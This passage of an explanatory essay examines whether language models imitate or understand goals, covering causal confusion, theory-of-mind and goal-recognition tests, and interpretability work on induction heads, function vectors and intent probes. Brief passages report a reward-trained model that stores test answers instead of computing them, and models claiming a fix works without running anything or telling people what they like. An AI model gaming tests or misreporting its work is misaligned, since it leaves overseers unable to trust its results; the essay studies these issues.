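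Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes for 30 frames of video. The brake light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops braking. A system that brakes whenever it sees the light will match the driver on every frame except the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. Finding the pedestrian in the picture is much harder than detecting the light, so training may well produce a system that relies on the light. When that system drives and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the system doesn't brake and the light never comes on.

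Covering the light would correct the mistake, but more recordings of the same kind would not. De Haan and colleagues added a record of the previous action to what cloned systems saw in video games and simulated control tasks. The systems performed worse, which confirmed that extra information can do harm. To fix this, the researchers trained a system that could try out different assumptions about which inputs mattered. They then chose between the assumptions by letting the system act or by asking the expert, both of which supply evidence that the recordings lack.

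A language model could make a similar mistake. Programmers often write "that fixed it" after changing a line of code, because they ran the program and it worked. If the text does not include the run, it shows only that these words tend to follow the change. The model may then write the same words after its own changes without running anything.

### A model's own words as evidence

*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) analyses a different error, which can occur even if a model has learned the training text perfectly. It arises when the demonstrator knew something the text leaves out.

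A model might be trained on doctors' notes that record the prescription but not the test result behind it. In this invented example, 30% of patients with a certain cough have a bacterial infection. The doctors know which ones, and prescribe antibiotics to 95% of those patients and 5% of the others. When the model is asked to treat a new patient without a test result, it copies the doctors' overall rate and prescribes antibiotics with a probability of 0.32 (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05).

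Suppose it does prescribe them. The prescription is now part of the text, and in the training notes a prescription was good evidence of infection. If the model continues as it would with a doctor's note, it will put the probability of infection at

$$P(\text{infection} \mid \text{antibiotics}) = \frac{0.285}{0.32} \approx 0.89$$

But the model chose the antibiotics without knowing anything about this patient, so the probability should still be 0.3:

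$$P(\text{infection} \mid do(\text{antibiotics})) = P(\text{infection}) = 0.3$$

The model may then confidently tell the patient about an infection when its only evidence is its own guess. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The figure of 0.89 would be correct if the model were predicting the rest of a real doctor's note, but it is wrong when the model is doing the doctor's job. They show that a model can learn to treat its actions as interventions if a teacher responds to what the model did, instead of only supplying finished examples.

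This also helps explain why Lampinen's network succeeded. The expert it imitated began each episode by experimenting, and the record included the results, so the expert's later choices depended only on information the network could see. Imitation is safer when people record how they found something out, not just what they decided.

### Training on success

Post-training that rewards success works on what the model itself writes. If *x* is a problem, *y* the model's answer and *R* the reward, the training tries to increase

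$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

A model gets no reward for outputting "that fixed it" if the program still crashes. The training therefore supplies some of the evidence missing from the last two examples, at least for tasks where something checks the result.

Yiu and colleagues made an exception for reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. They thought that such systems, especially those that build a model of their surroundings, come closer to seeking truth, although the two they tested were still very limited. By their standard, a language model trained on whether its programs run is doing something besides transmission. Training on human ratings is a less clear case, as Farrell and colleagues treat the ratings as another way human judgement enters the system.

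In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that the cultural-technology view ignores reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Gopnik replied that these models find patterns in the steps people have written down and reproduce them elsewhere, like a child applying a formula for multiplication. She said they make false statements because they are trained to give answers people will like. She would be impressed, she said, if they designed experiments that revealed something new about the world.

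Her reply explains where the steps come from better than how a model chooses among them. Human text may supply every step, but rewarding correct answers favours combinations that work, including ones nobody has written. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If that counts as generalising within existing knowledge, so does most of what mathematicians do. Her point about liking applies when people rate the answers, but not when a program checks proofs. Her demand for experiments holds up better, because a proof can be correct without showing what causes what.

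Farrell and Shalizi restated the view in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They describe language models as "coarse-grainings" of text, or summaries that keep some features and lose others, which are then processed further to suit them to more complex tasks. They add that optimisers adjust the models' weights during training, but the models are not optimisers themselves.

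Neither point rules out that language models represent goals or causes. Farrell and Shalizi count scientific models as coarse-grainings too, and a scientific model can contain causes. A system can also represent someone else's goals without optimising anything itself. The term "imitation engine" still fits pretraining, where a language model gets most of its knowledge, but it no longer describes everything that shapes the model's behaviour.

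However, reward can teach a model the wrong goal. If the reward depends on a program passing ten tests, a program that stores the ten expected answers gets the same reward as one that does the calculation. A model trained this way may learn a lot about what causes tests to pass without learning what the person who wrote them wanted.

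## Can models tell what someone is trying to do?

A language model can't pull a toy dumbbell apart, so researchers who want to know whether it understands a failed attempt have to describe the attempt in words. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogToM*, a broad test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people want, know, believe and feel. They turned 46 types of psychological task into 8,513 multiple-choice questions, in Chinese and English, and gave them to 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. One of the 46 task types adapts Meltzoff's experiment with toddlers.

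### The slip as a multiple-choice question

In one example story, Kazuha stands in front of some bamboo and swings a sword, which narrowly misses the bamboo and scratches a passing white cat. Kazuha thinks the goal has not been achieved. The model has to choose the action that would achieve it.

| Answer | What it takes from the scene |
|---|---|
| Cut the bamboo with an axe (correct) | The goal, reached by another means |
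| Kill the cat with a kitchen knife | What the sword actually hit |
| Crack a whip loudly | The noise the sword made |
| Perform a sword dance | The movement |

The wrong answers are well chosen, because a model that matches movements should pick the dance and one that matches results should pick the cat. The right answer involves a tool that Kazuha never touched, so a model can't identify it from the word "sword".

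Tong and colleagues show the models' accuracy on this task only in a chart, without the figures. Two graduate students gave the same answer to about 96% of the questions, and whenever they agreed, GPT-5.1 had given that answer too. But GPT-5.1 had also written most of the questions, so this mainly shows that its answer key was sound. Across all 46 tasks, where guessing would give 25%, the early Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55%, and GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%.

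Even a perfect score on the sword questions would be weaker evidence of understanding goals than the toddlers' 40 target acts in 50 trials. The model reads that Kazuha had a goal and missed it, and it can get the target of the swing from the words "missing the bamboo". The toddlers saw only hands and a toy. Nobody asked them a question, and they could have banged the toy on the table or ignored it. They also had to produce a result they had never seen, whereas a model only has to recognise it in a list.

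The test also lacks an equivalent of Meltzoff's handling group, which he used to check whether the toys alone suggested the target act. The researchers would need a story in which Kazuha stands near the bamboo with a sword but doesn't swing at it. Without one, a model could choose the axe because people with blades near bamboo usually want to cut it.

Some of the models did worst on tasks that very young children pass. In one task, from a 1997 experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, the model is told that it loves cookies, and that another person grimaces at cookies and carrots but enjoys broccoli. It then has to choose which food to give that person. The 22 models averaged around 60%. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%, so far below chance that it must have favoured a wrong answer, probably the cookies it was told it loves.

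GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on questions about who knows what based on what they have seen, a skill children master earlier. Tong and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that models simulate theory of mind by matching patterns in language. The design of the questions may partly explain the result. One question has five named characters, including one who is asleep, one who leaves and one who arrives halfway through. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without first working anything out in writing.

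### Working out a goal from a list of actions

Researchers in automated planning study a version of this problem called goal recognition. The recogniser receives the rules of a small world, its starting state, a list of possible goals and some of the actions somebody took, in order. In *Blocks World*, for example, the actions are picking up and stacking lettered blocks, and the possible goals are about 20 final arrangements. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models such problems without worked examples. Each model had to score every possible goal and return the highest-scoring one, or several if they tied.

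The baseline was a conventional program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal *G* against the observed actions *O* by

$$\text{score}(G, O) = \frac{\text{landmarks of } G \text{ that appear in } O}{\text{all landmarks of } G}$$

If a certain stack can't be built without four particular actions, and three of them have appeared, that stack scores 0.75.

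The first figure in each cell below is how often the goals a recogniser named included the true one. The figure in brackets is precision, which gives less credit when the recogniser names several goals, so a set of four that includes the true goal counts as a quarter.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% (39%) | 69% (64%) | 99% (89%) |
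| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% (28%) | 77% (54%) | 97% (94%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% (15%) | 45% (32%) | 79% (66%) |
| GPT-4o | 44% (16%) | 36% (23%) | 45% (32%) |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% (3%) | 7% (6%) | 25% (24%) |

GPT-OSS appears to beat the landmark program when evidence is scarce because it named about five goals at a time, while the program averaged 1.3. In the simplest of the four worlds, which has only two possible goals, GPT-4o scored 100% after seeing a tenth of the actions because it nearly always named both. The landmark program had higher precision until the recognisers saw every action.

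The last column also provides the weakest evidence that a model can infer goals. A complete plan achieves the goal, so a recogniser only needs to work out how the blocks ended up and find that arrangement in the list. Tests that show children successful demonstrations have the same weakness.

GPT-OSS tended to work out what the observed actions had produced and pick the goal that matched it most closely, so when actions were missing, it sometimes mistook a halfway stage for the goal. GPT-5.4 was better at treating the actions as progress towards a goal, but it often settled on one too early. GPT-4o's explanations contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour whichever goal came first in the list.

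Gusmão and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's flat results that it relied on what it already knew about such worlds and failed to use the new evidence. That may be right, but the prompt required the scores before the explanation, so a model that does not reason privately could not work through the actions first. GPT-OSS, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, perhaps because it wrote roughly six to nine times as much text per problem. But extra text was not enough by itself, since Qwen wrote the most and often returned an empty answer. The prompt also did not say that actions might be missing, which led some models to declare a sequence impossible.

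### Adding Bayes' rule

In stories about ordinary life, models can also confuse what someone wanted with what they got. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a person who starts in a room with a view of an open Chinese restaurant. The person walks on until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, sees that it is closed, and turns back to eat Chinese food, though a Mexican restaurant is also open. Most readers would infer that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

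The important clue is that the person left the Chinese restaurant. The paper's ideal observer assumes that people move at random 1% of the time and give any restaurant out of sight a 0.95 probability of being open. Someone who most wants Japanese food will then head towards it about 94% of the time, while someone who most wants Chinese food will walk away from it at most 1% of the time. If the two preferences start out equally likely, this one move raises the probability that the person prefers Japanese food to

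$$\frac{0.94}{0.94 + 0.01} \approx 0.99$$

The Chinese meal at the end hardly changes this, because the person's first choice was closed.

GPT-4o assigned probabilities to 20 possible descriptions of the person's tastes, so treating them all as equally likely would have given the correct one 5%. It gave that description 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. With two more elaborate prompting methods, it gave a higher probability to the person preferring Chinese food, which is what the person ended up eating.

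Gelpí and colleagues got better results by dividing the work between GPT-4o and an ordinary program. GPT-4o took one description at a time and estimated how likely a person with those tastes would be to make each possible move. The program then combined the estimates using Bayes' rule, which makes the system a form of inverse planning. The correct description now received a probability of 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the same description rightly received only 0.3%.

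A second experiment tested seven models on ten routes. The combined system's answers correlated with the ideal observer's for every model, and with GPT-4o the correlation was 0.94. When prompted directly, none of the models produced a significant correlation. So these models had useful knowledge of what a person with a given goal would do, but they didn't reliably work backward from a person's actions to the goal. They were all GPT-4o or weaker, and a newer model that reasons at length might be able to do this on its own. The combined system also used a separate request for every description, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

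The combined system also did well on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people searching for things in an apartment. It answered 67.5% of the goal questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. The largest difference was on questions where the person's beliefs had changed during the search. GPT-4 alone got 2.7% of these right, the combined system 80.4%, and people 65.0%.

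A more recent comparison also favours explicit planning. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) had 60 people infer goals and actions from scenes of block building. Their planning model accounts for a body with two hands, imprecise movements and gravity, so it can recognise that somebody might pull out a supporting block to make the ones above it drop into place. Its answers were consistently closer to people's than ChatGPT v5.0's were. However, the comparison measures resemblance to human judgements. ChatGPT was also tested as a vision-language model, so it may have misread the blocks rather than the builder's purpose.

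### Following the intent or the wording

Two people who want the same thing from a chatbot will word their requests differently. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measured how much the wording matters. They used 24 estimation questions on subjects such as travel and personal finance, each with 12 sets of details. Changing someone's income in a tax question, for example, counts as changing the intent. They made ten versions of each question by translating it through several languages and back into English, then collected 25 answers to every version from each of five open models.

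They split the variation in the answers into three parts. If *v* is a numerical answer, *I* the intent and *p* the exact prompt, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\big) + \mathbb{E}_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]$$

The three terms are variation due to intent, variation due to wording, and the variation that remains when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

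In an invented example, two wordings of a question about a short drive get average answers of 2 and 3 hours, and the same two wordings for a long drive get 5 and 6. The averages for the two drives are 2.5 and 5.5, a variance of 2.25. Wording adds 0.25, and variation between repeated answers to the same prompt adds 0.5. Of the total variance of 3, intent (which drive the question is about) accounts for 75%, wording for 8% and variation between repeated answers for 17%.

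In the experiment, intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers from the two smallest models, Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% in the other three. Most of the small models' variation was between answers to the same prompt. The larger models responded more to the intent, but also more to the wording. Size did not fully explain the difference, since a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion. There is no human baseline, and people's estimates would vary too.

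The test is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The intent changes when a detail in the prompt changes, so a model can follow the intent by reading that detail correctly. Kunievsky and Evans even count a question about a coin toss and one about the sign of a random number as having the same intent, because both should produce an even split between 0 and 1. The measure is useful for showing whether phrasing distracts a model, but none of the prompts has the user ask for one thing while plainly wanting another, which would be the closest equivalent to the adult's hand slipping.

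### Movements without objects

A model that reads about an action doesn't have to recognise it by sight. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognise an action from the movement itself. They recorded two actors miming actions such as playing the violin or shooting a basketball, then transferred the movements to animated characters. The videos show no violin or ball. Models had to name each action, either by choosing from four options or in their own words. The table compares the best model with people.

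| Background | Gemini 1.5 Flash, four options | Gemini 1.5 Flash, own words | People, four options | People, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 52.3% | 19.8% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| Fits the action, such as a basketball court | 68.6% | 51.2% | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| Doesn't fit, such as a living room | 37.2% | 12.8% | 99.2% | 93.4% |

The background made little difference to people but a large difference to the model. All the models answered the four-option questions almost perfectly when shown ordinary footage of the same actions, with the barbell and gym visible. They seem to have recognised actions largely from the objects and settings that usually accompany them.

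Cho and colleagues also asked Gemini to describe each movement before naming it. Against a blank background, the description was partly wrong 54% of the time and completely wrong 16% of the time. In another 13% of cases, the description was right but Gemini drew the wrong conclusion, as when it described the wind-up and forward swing of a baseball pitch and then answered "bowling". So most of the failures seem to have happened before Gemini inferred any purpose, though a model's written description is not a perfect record of what it took in. Giving GPT-4o Mini three worked examples raised its score from 41.9% to 74.4% when it chose from four options, but didn't help when it had to answer in its own words.

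Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models on clips that show only dots at a person's joints. People can recognise walking or dancing from these dots alone. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to pick the action or its intention from three options. They averaged 38% for single figures and 35% for pairs, when guessing would give 33%. People scored about 93%.

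This result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The models received eight consecutive frames from the middle of each clip, at 128 by 128 pixels. At 24 frames a second, that is a third of a second of movement, which is hardly enough to tell sweeping from mopping. The human baseline comes from two people. The intention questions also add little, because the models mostly got intentions right for the same actions they named correctly.

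A model that recognises a mimed basketball shot can add from general knowledge that players want the ball to go in, so naming a mime doesn't show that the model can identify a goal from movement. Animations of simple shapes are a better test, because the movements are easy to see and have no familiar name. Gandhi and colleagues used such animations to build the Baby Intuitions Benchmark in 2021. In one of its tests, a shape repeatedly moves to one of two objects, and then the objects change places. A watcher who has identified a goal should expect the shape to go to the same object, while one who has learned only the movement should expect it to go to the same place.

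In a 2023 study, the group tested 11-month-old infants on the benchmark. The infants expected the shape to go to the object and to take an efficient route. Neural networks trained on similar videos predicted neither. The videos contained enough information to succeed, since in 2022 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had solved most of the benchmark almost perfectly with a Bayesian model that reasons about an agent's goals. The neural networks were small and specialised, so their failure is now mostly of historical interest and is weak evidence about language models.

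Models therefore fail the text tests and the video tests for different reasons. The restaurant and block problems describe every observed action exactly, so a model that picks the wrong goal can't have misperceived the movement. In the mime and dot tests, models often fail to recognize what the person did, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of how well they infer goals. Giving models accurate written descriptions of the same mimes would help separate the two problems, because any remaining errors would come from interpreting the actions rather than seeing them.

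### Have the models seen the tests?

Language models were probably trained on descriptions of many of the experiments that inspired these tests. Meltzoff's study was published in 1995, and textbooks explain what the children did and why it matters. A model could complete a failed action in a story because it has learned that such stories end this way, much as some of the models Yiu and colleagues tested may have repeated the group's own articles.

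The history of false-belief tests shows that the worry is reasonable. In the usual version, someone puts an object away, another person moves it, and the question is where the first person will look. After language models did well on 40 such problems, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them. Tomer Ullman and others then found that small changes to the stories made models fail. In *CogToM*, too, accuracy is mostly between 90% and 100% on the types of question that earlier tests used, but varies much more on newly added types. This could be because training covered the older types, but the new ones may also just be harder.

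Writing new stories only partly solves the problem. Tong and colleagues' scenes are new, so a model can't have memorised them word for word, but it can still recognise the structure of a failed attempt. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the scenes and then took the test, which may have favoured it and other models that write similar prose.

The same concern applies to tests that use photographs. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 37 models on 100 images of ambiguous social situations. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy in judging people's intentions. All 37 models did worse than guessing on a separate task, working out how a group of cans looked to a doll facing it from another side. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that images like those in the intention test may be common in training data. Still photographs also show mainly objects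 and settings, the clues that models lacked in the mime test.

However, exposure can't explain everything. Some models failed the broccoli experiment even though it has been in print since 1997. Exposure also does little to explain why GPT-4o failed the restaurant problem when asked directly but supplied the right ingredients when asked about one preference at a time. To test the role of exposure in goal recognition, researchers could replace the names of the blocks and actions with meaningless words and keep the rules the same. Gusmão and colleagues point out that this makes language models much worse at planning, but they have not yet tried it on goal recognition.

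The models did badly on the mimes, which were newly recorded and so are the least likely of these materials to have been in training data. But the models also had more trouble seeing what was happening in the mimes than in the other materials. An accurate written description of a failed attempt with an unfamiliar object, without words like "missing", would avoid both the training-data problem and the vision problem.

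## What inside a language model does the copying?

Researchers can't tell from a model's answer to a story about a failed attempt whether the model worked out the goal or recognised a familiar kind of story. If they have the model's weights, they can investigate further by reading the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, changing some of them and running it again, which nobody can do with a child.

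Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final vector at the last position. Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another, so anything a model copies from earlier in a prompt has to go through them. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model, has 1,024 heads.

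At each position, a head computes a query *q* and compares it with a key *k* at every position so far. The better the match, the more the head takes of that position's value *v*:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \Big(\sum_i w_i v_i\Big) W_O$$

Here *d* is the length of the query, and *W*ₒ converts the result into a vector that the head can add to the current one. If one of ten positions has a match score (the exponent in the formula) of 5 and the others have 0, that position gets 94% of the weight.

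### Copying the next token

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains "A B" and, some time later, "A" again.

1. At B's position, a head in an earlier layer adds the information that the previous token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches positions that follow an A, so the head attends to B.
3. The head copies B's identity to the current position, which makes B more probable as the next token.

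None of these steps depends on what A and B mean, so this is a very clear case of copying surface patterns. Researchers identify induction heads by giving a model the same string of random tokens twice in a row and measuring how strongly each head, during the repeat, attends to the token that followed the current one the first time.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. Small models got better at using earlier text at the point in training when induction heads appeared, and got worse at it when the researchers removed those heads. If the same were true of larger models, following examples in a prompt would mostly be a form of mimicry.

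### Copying the meaning

Token-by-token copying doesn't explain translation, in which "pommes de terre" has to become "potatoes". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of head, called a concept induction head, in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. These heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

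Feucht and colleagues tested concept heads and token heads separately by replacing the outputs of selected heads with their averages, which removes whatever those heads contribute to a particular prompt. The models had to copy or convert lists of ten words. Without the concept heads, they got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy verbatim. Without the token heads, they couldn't copy nonsense but could still translate. They could still copy ordinary English words with either kind removed, since a model can copy those words using either kind. The pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, one of the four models.

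With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Instead of copying a Python loop, Llama 3 8B wrote a one-line expression that did the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to how a patient read "canary" as "parrot" after a brain injury.

They also took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating a Spanish word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. If the Spanish word meant "child", Llama 2 gave the Chinese word for "child". These heads therefore carry information that isn't tied to a particular language. But a paraphrase can preserve everything a text says, including the writer's mistakes, without any representation of why somebody wrote it. So the rewritten loop isn't necessarily emulation, even though it gets the same result by other means.

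### Carrying the task

A model that sees "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" needs more than the meaning of "fast", because it also has to know that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples show. To extract it, researchers run many prompts that demonstrate a task *t*, average each of these heads' outputs and add up the averages:

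$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of heads and *ā*ᵗ is the average output of head *a* on that task. Adding this function vector to the model's internal state on a prompt with no examples tends to make the model carry out the task. This also works in ordinary prose that looks nothing like the original list. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors often contain information about the kind of output the task requires, but this information was not enough to rebuild the vectors.

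*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on abstract patterns in which the last item repeats the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Without examples, the model got 1% of the ABA prompts and 11% of the ABB prompts right. Adding the matching function vector raised these figures to 86% and 89%. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was 0.5%, so the improvement depended on which vector was added.

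Function-vector heads also do a different job from concept heads. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one, Llama 2 translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Moving the concept heads' outputs changes which word the model translates, but not the language it translates into.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples?

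Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for each type and took the top 2% on each score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn lowered it more than removing random heads. But heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so the induction heads they removed included some that carried information about the task. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models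 above 1 billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still cut accuracy substantially.

Part of the earlier disagreement came from what researchers had measured. Olsson and colleagues had used

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

The difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th shows how much the model benefits from having more text to go on. In reasonably large models, this difference depends more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can pick up a task from ten examples.

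Induction heads may still help function-vector heads develop. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but the reverse did not occur. Accuracy on the example tasks began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so models may start out on these tasks by copying literally.

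Later work mostly supports the ranking but complicates it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models built by adding or reusing layers. In these models, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples, but induction heads became more important for predicting tokens late in a text. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some heads that respond to the task make the correct answer less likely.

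### Present or used

A function vector encodes what the examples have in common. To find out whether a model also represents a person's goal, researchers often begin by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal state. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a translation model whose first layer might carry information about whether the input is English or French. If a probe can learn to predict the language from that layer, the layer carries that information.

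A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its internal states. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues removed properties from models' internal states in 2021 and measured the effect. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task. Information about the future is especially easy to mistake for planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that such information may simply help with the current prediction. A model reading about a bride trying on a dress might represent "wedding" because that helps it predict words about dresses, without planning to write about a wedding.

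Interventions provide stronger evidence, though removing a state and adding one establish different things.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read a state with a probe | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Remove or weaken the state | The model was relying on it | Whether the change damaged something else as well |
| Add a state, or swap in one from another prompt | The state can change the output | Whether the model would have used it that way by itself |

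The strength of the added signal matters too. In the ABA experiment, the researchers added the function vector at 25 times its original size.

### Planning a rhyme

To write a couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could look for a rhyme when it gets to the end of the line, or pick the word first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied which of these Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They trained a second network to approximate the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word.

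The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line ended with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of that line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude changed the wording to lead up to "habit".

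They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. When they varied the position of the injection in one example, it worked only at the line break. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

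Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to produce words that prepare for the later word. Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must say "an" before it can say "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they analysed, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, usually produced "an", and the two smallest always produced "a". Weakening the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them often corrected models that had chosen the wrong article.

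Couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary success rate of about 60%. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the old ones did. The models seemed to plan the rhyme in advance but hardly chose the words before it to fit.

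Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They hid the first line of each couplet, deleted the last word of the second and had the model fill the gap. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than by chance. When they steered the model towards another rhyme, its lines led to that rhyme about as often.

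Some of the disagreement may come from the tests. Lines that end in "-ight" are often about light or the night, and a second line about the moon may well end in "night" without any planning for the sound. Maar and colleagues computed their steering vectors by averaging the model's state at the end of the first line over many lines with the same rhyme. If those lines tended to share a topic, the vectors could encode the topic as well as the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen changed features for particular sounds, which should avoid this problem, but they left the first line visible, so a model could rhyme with it whatever the second line said. The evidence for planning one word ahead is more consistent, since Maar and colleagues could also change "a" to "an" by steering a model towards a different answer.

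### Knowing what the sender wants

Representing what another person wants is closer to what the toddlers did than planning a word in one's own output. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for such representations using messages in which people showed a model something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some senders wanted recognition and others wanted criticism. The two messages in each pair ended with the same sentences and differed only in their openings, where, for instance, one sender was proud of the object and the other asked the model to be blunt.

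The probe read the model's state just before the model replied. Kwon trained it on seven pairs of openings and tested it on an eighth pair with different wording. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe was right every time at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words scored 48%, about the same as guessing. The probe's peak accuracy was also 100% in five other models.

In a harder version, the sender never says what they want, only that the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother or that it is going into a portfolio. The probe scored 87% to 95% on these messages, compared with 65% for the word counter. It did equally well on the original messages with two models that had not been through post-training, which fits Andreas' argument that predicting text pushes a model to infer things about the writer.

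The models did not always act on the information. Kwon gave them 60 messages from people who wanted recognition and counted how often they replied without giving unsolicited feedback. The second column shows the same measure after Kwon added a vector associated with wanting recognition to each model's internal state.

| Model | Normal replies | Replies with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
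| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models had a clear gap, but in the other three the effect of steering was within the margin of error. Telling Qwen2.5 3B what the sender wanted worked nearly as well as steering, at 93%. Telling it vaguely to consider what the person was looking for made things worse, at 45%.

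The gap between the probe's perfect score and the model's 65% success rate is smaller than it looks because they measure different things. Kwon trained the probe on labelled messages to choose between two answers, but nobody trained the model to make that distinction in its replies. Offering feedback on someone's birdhouse also isn't always a misunderstanding. Kwon acknowledges this and treats the success rate as a measure of whether the model's reply follows the represented intent, not whether the reply is right.

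Steering also changed replies it should have left alone. When Kwon applied the same vector to replies to people who had asked for blunt criticism, the share offering any fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. The effect of steering therefore doesn't show that the model recognized what the person wanted. Kwon argues that the vector isn't simply a "no feedback" switch, because it points in a largely different direction from one that separates replies with feedback from replies without. The vector that worked also came from a later layer than the one where the probe did best, and Kwon used it after a simpler vector had failed. In another contrast, between people who wanted support and people who wanted help, the probe still worked, but random vectors changed the replies as much as the learned one did.

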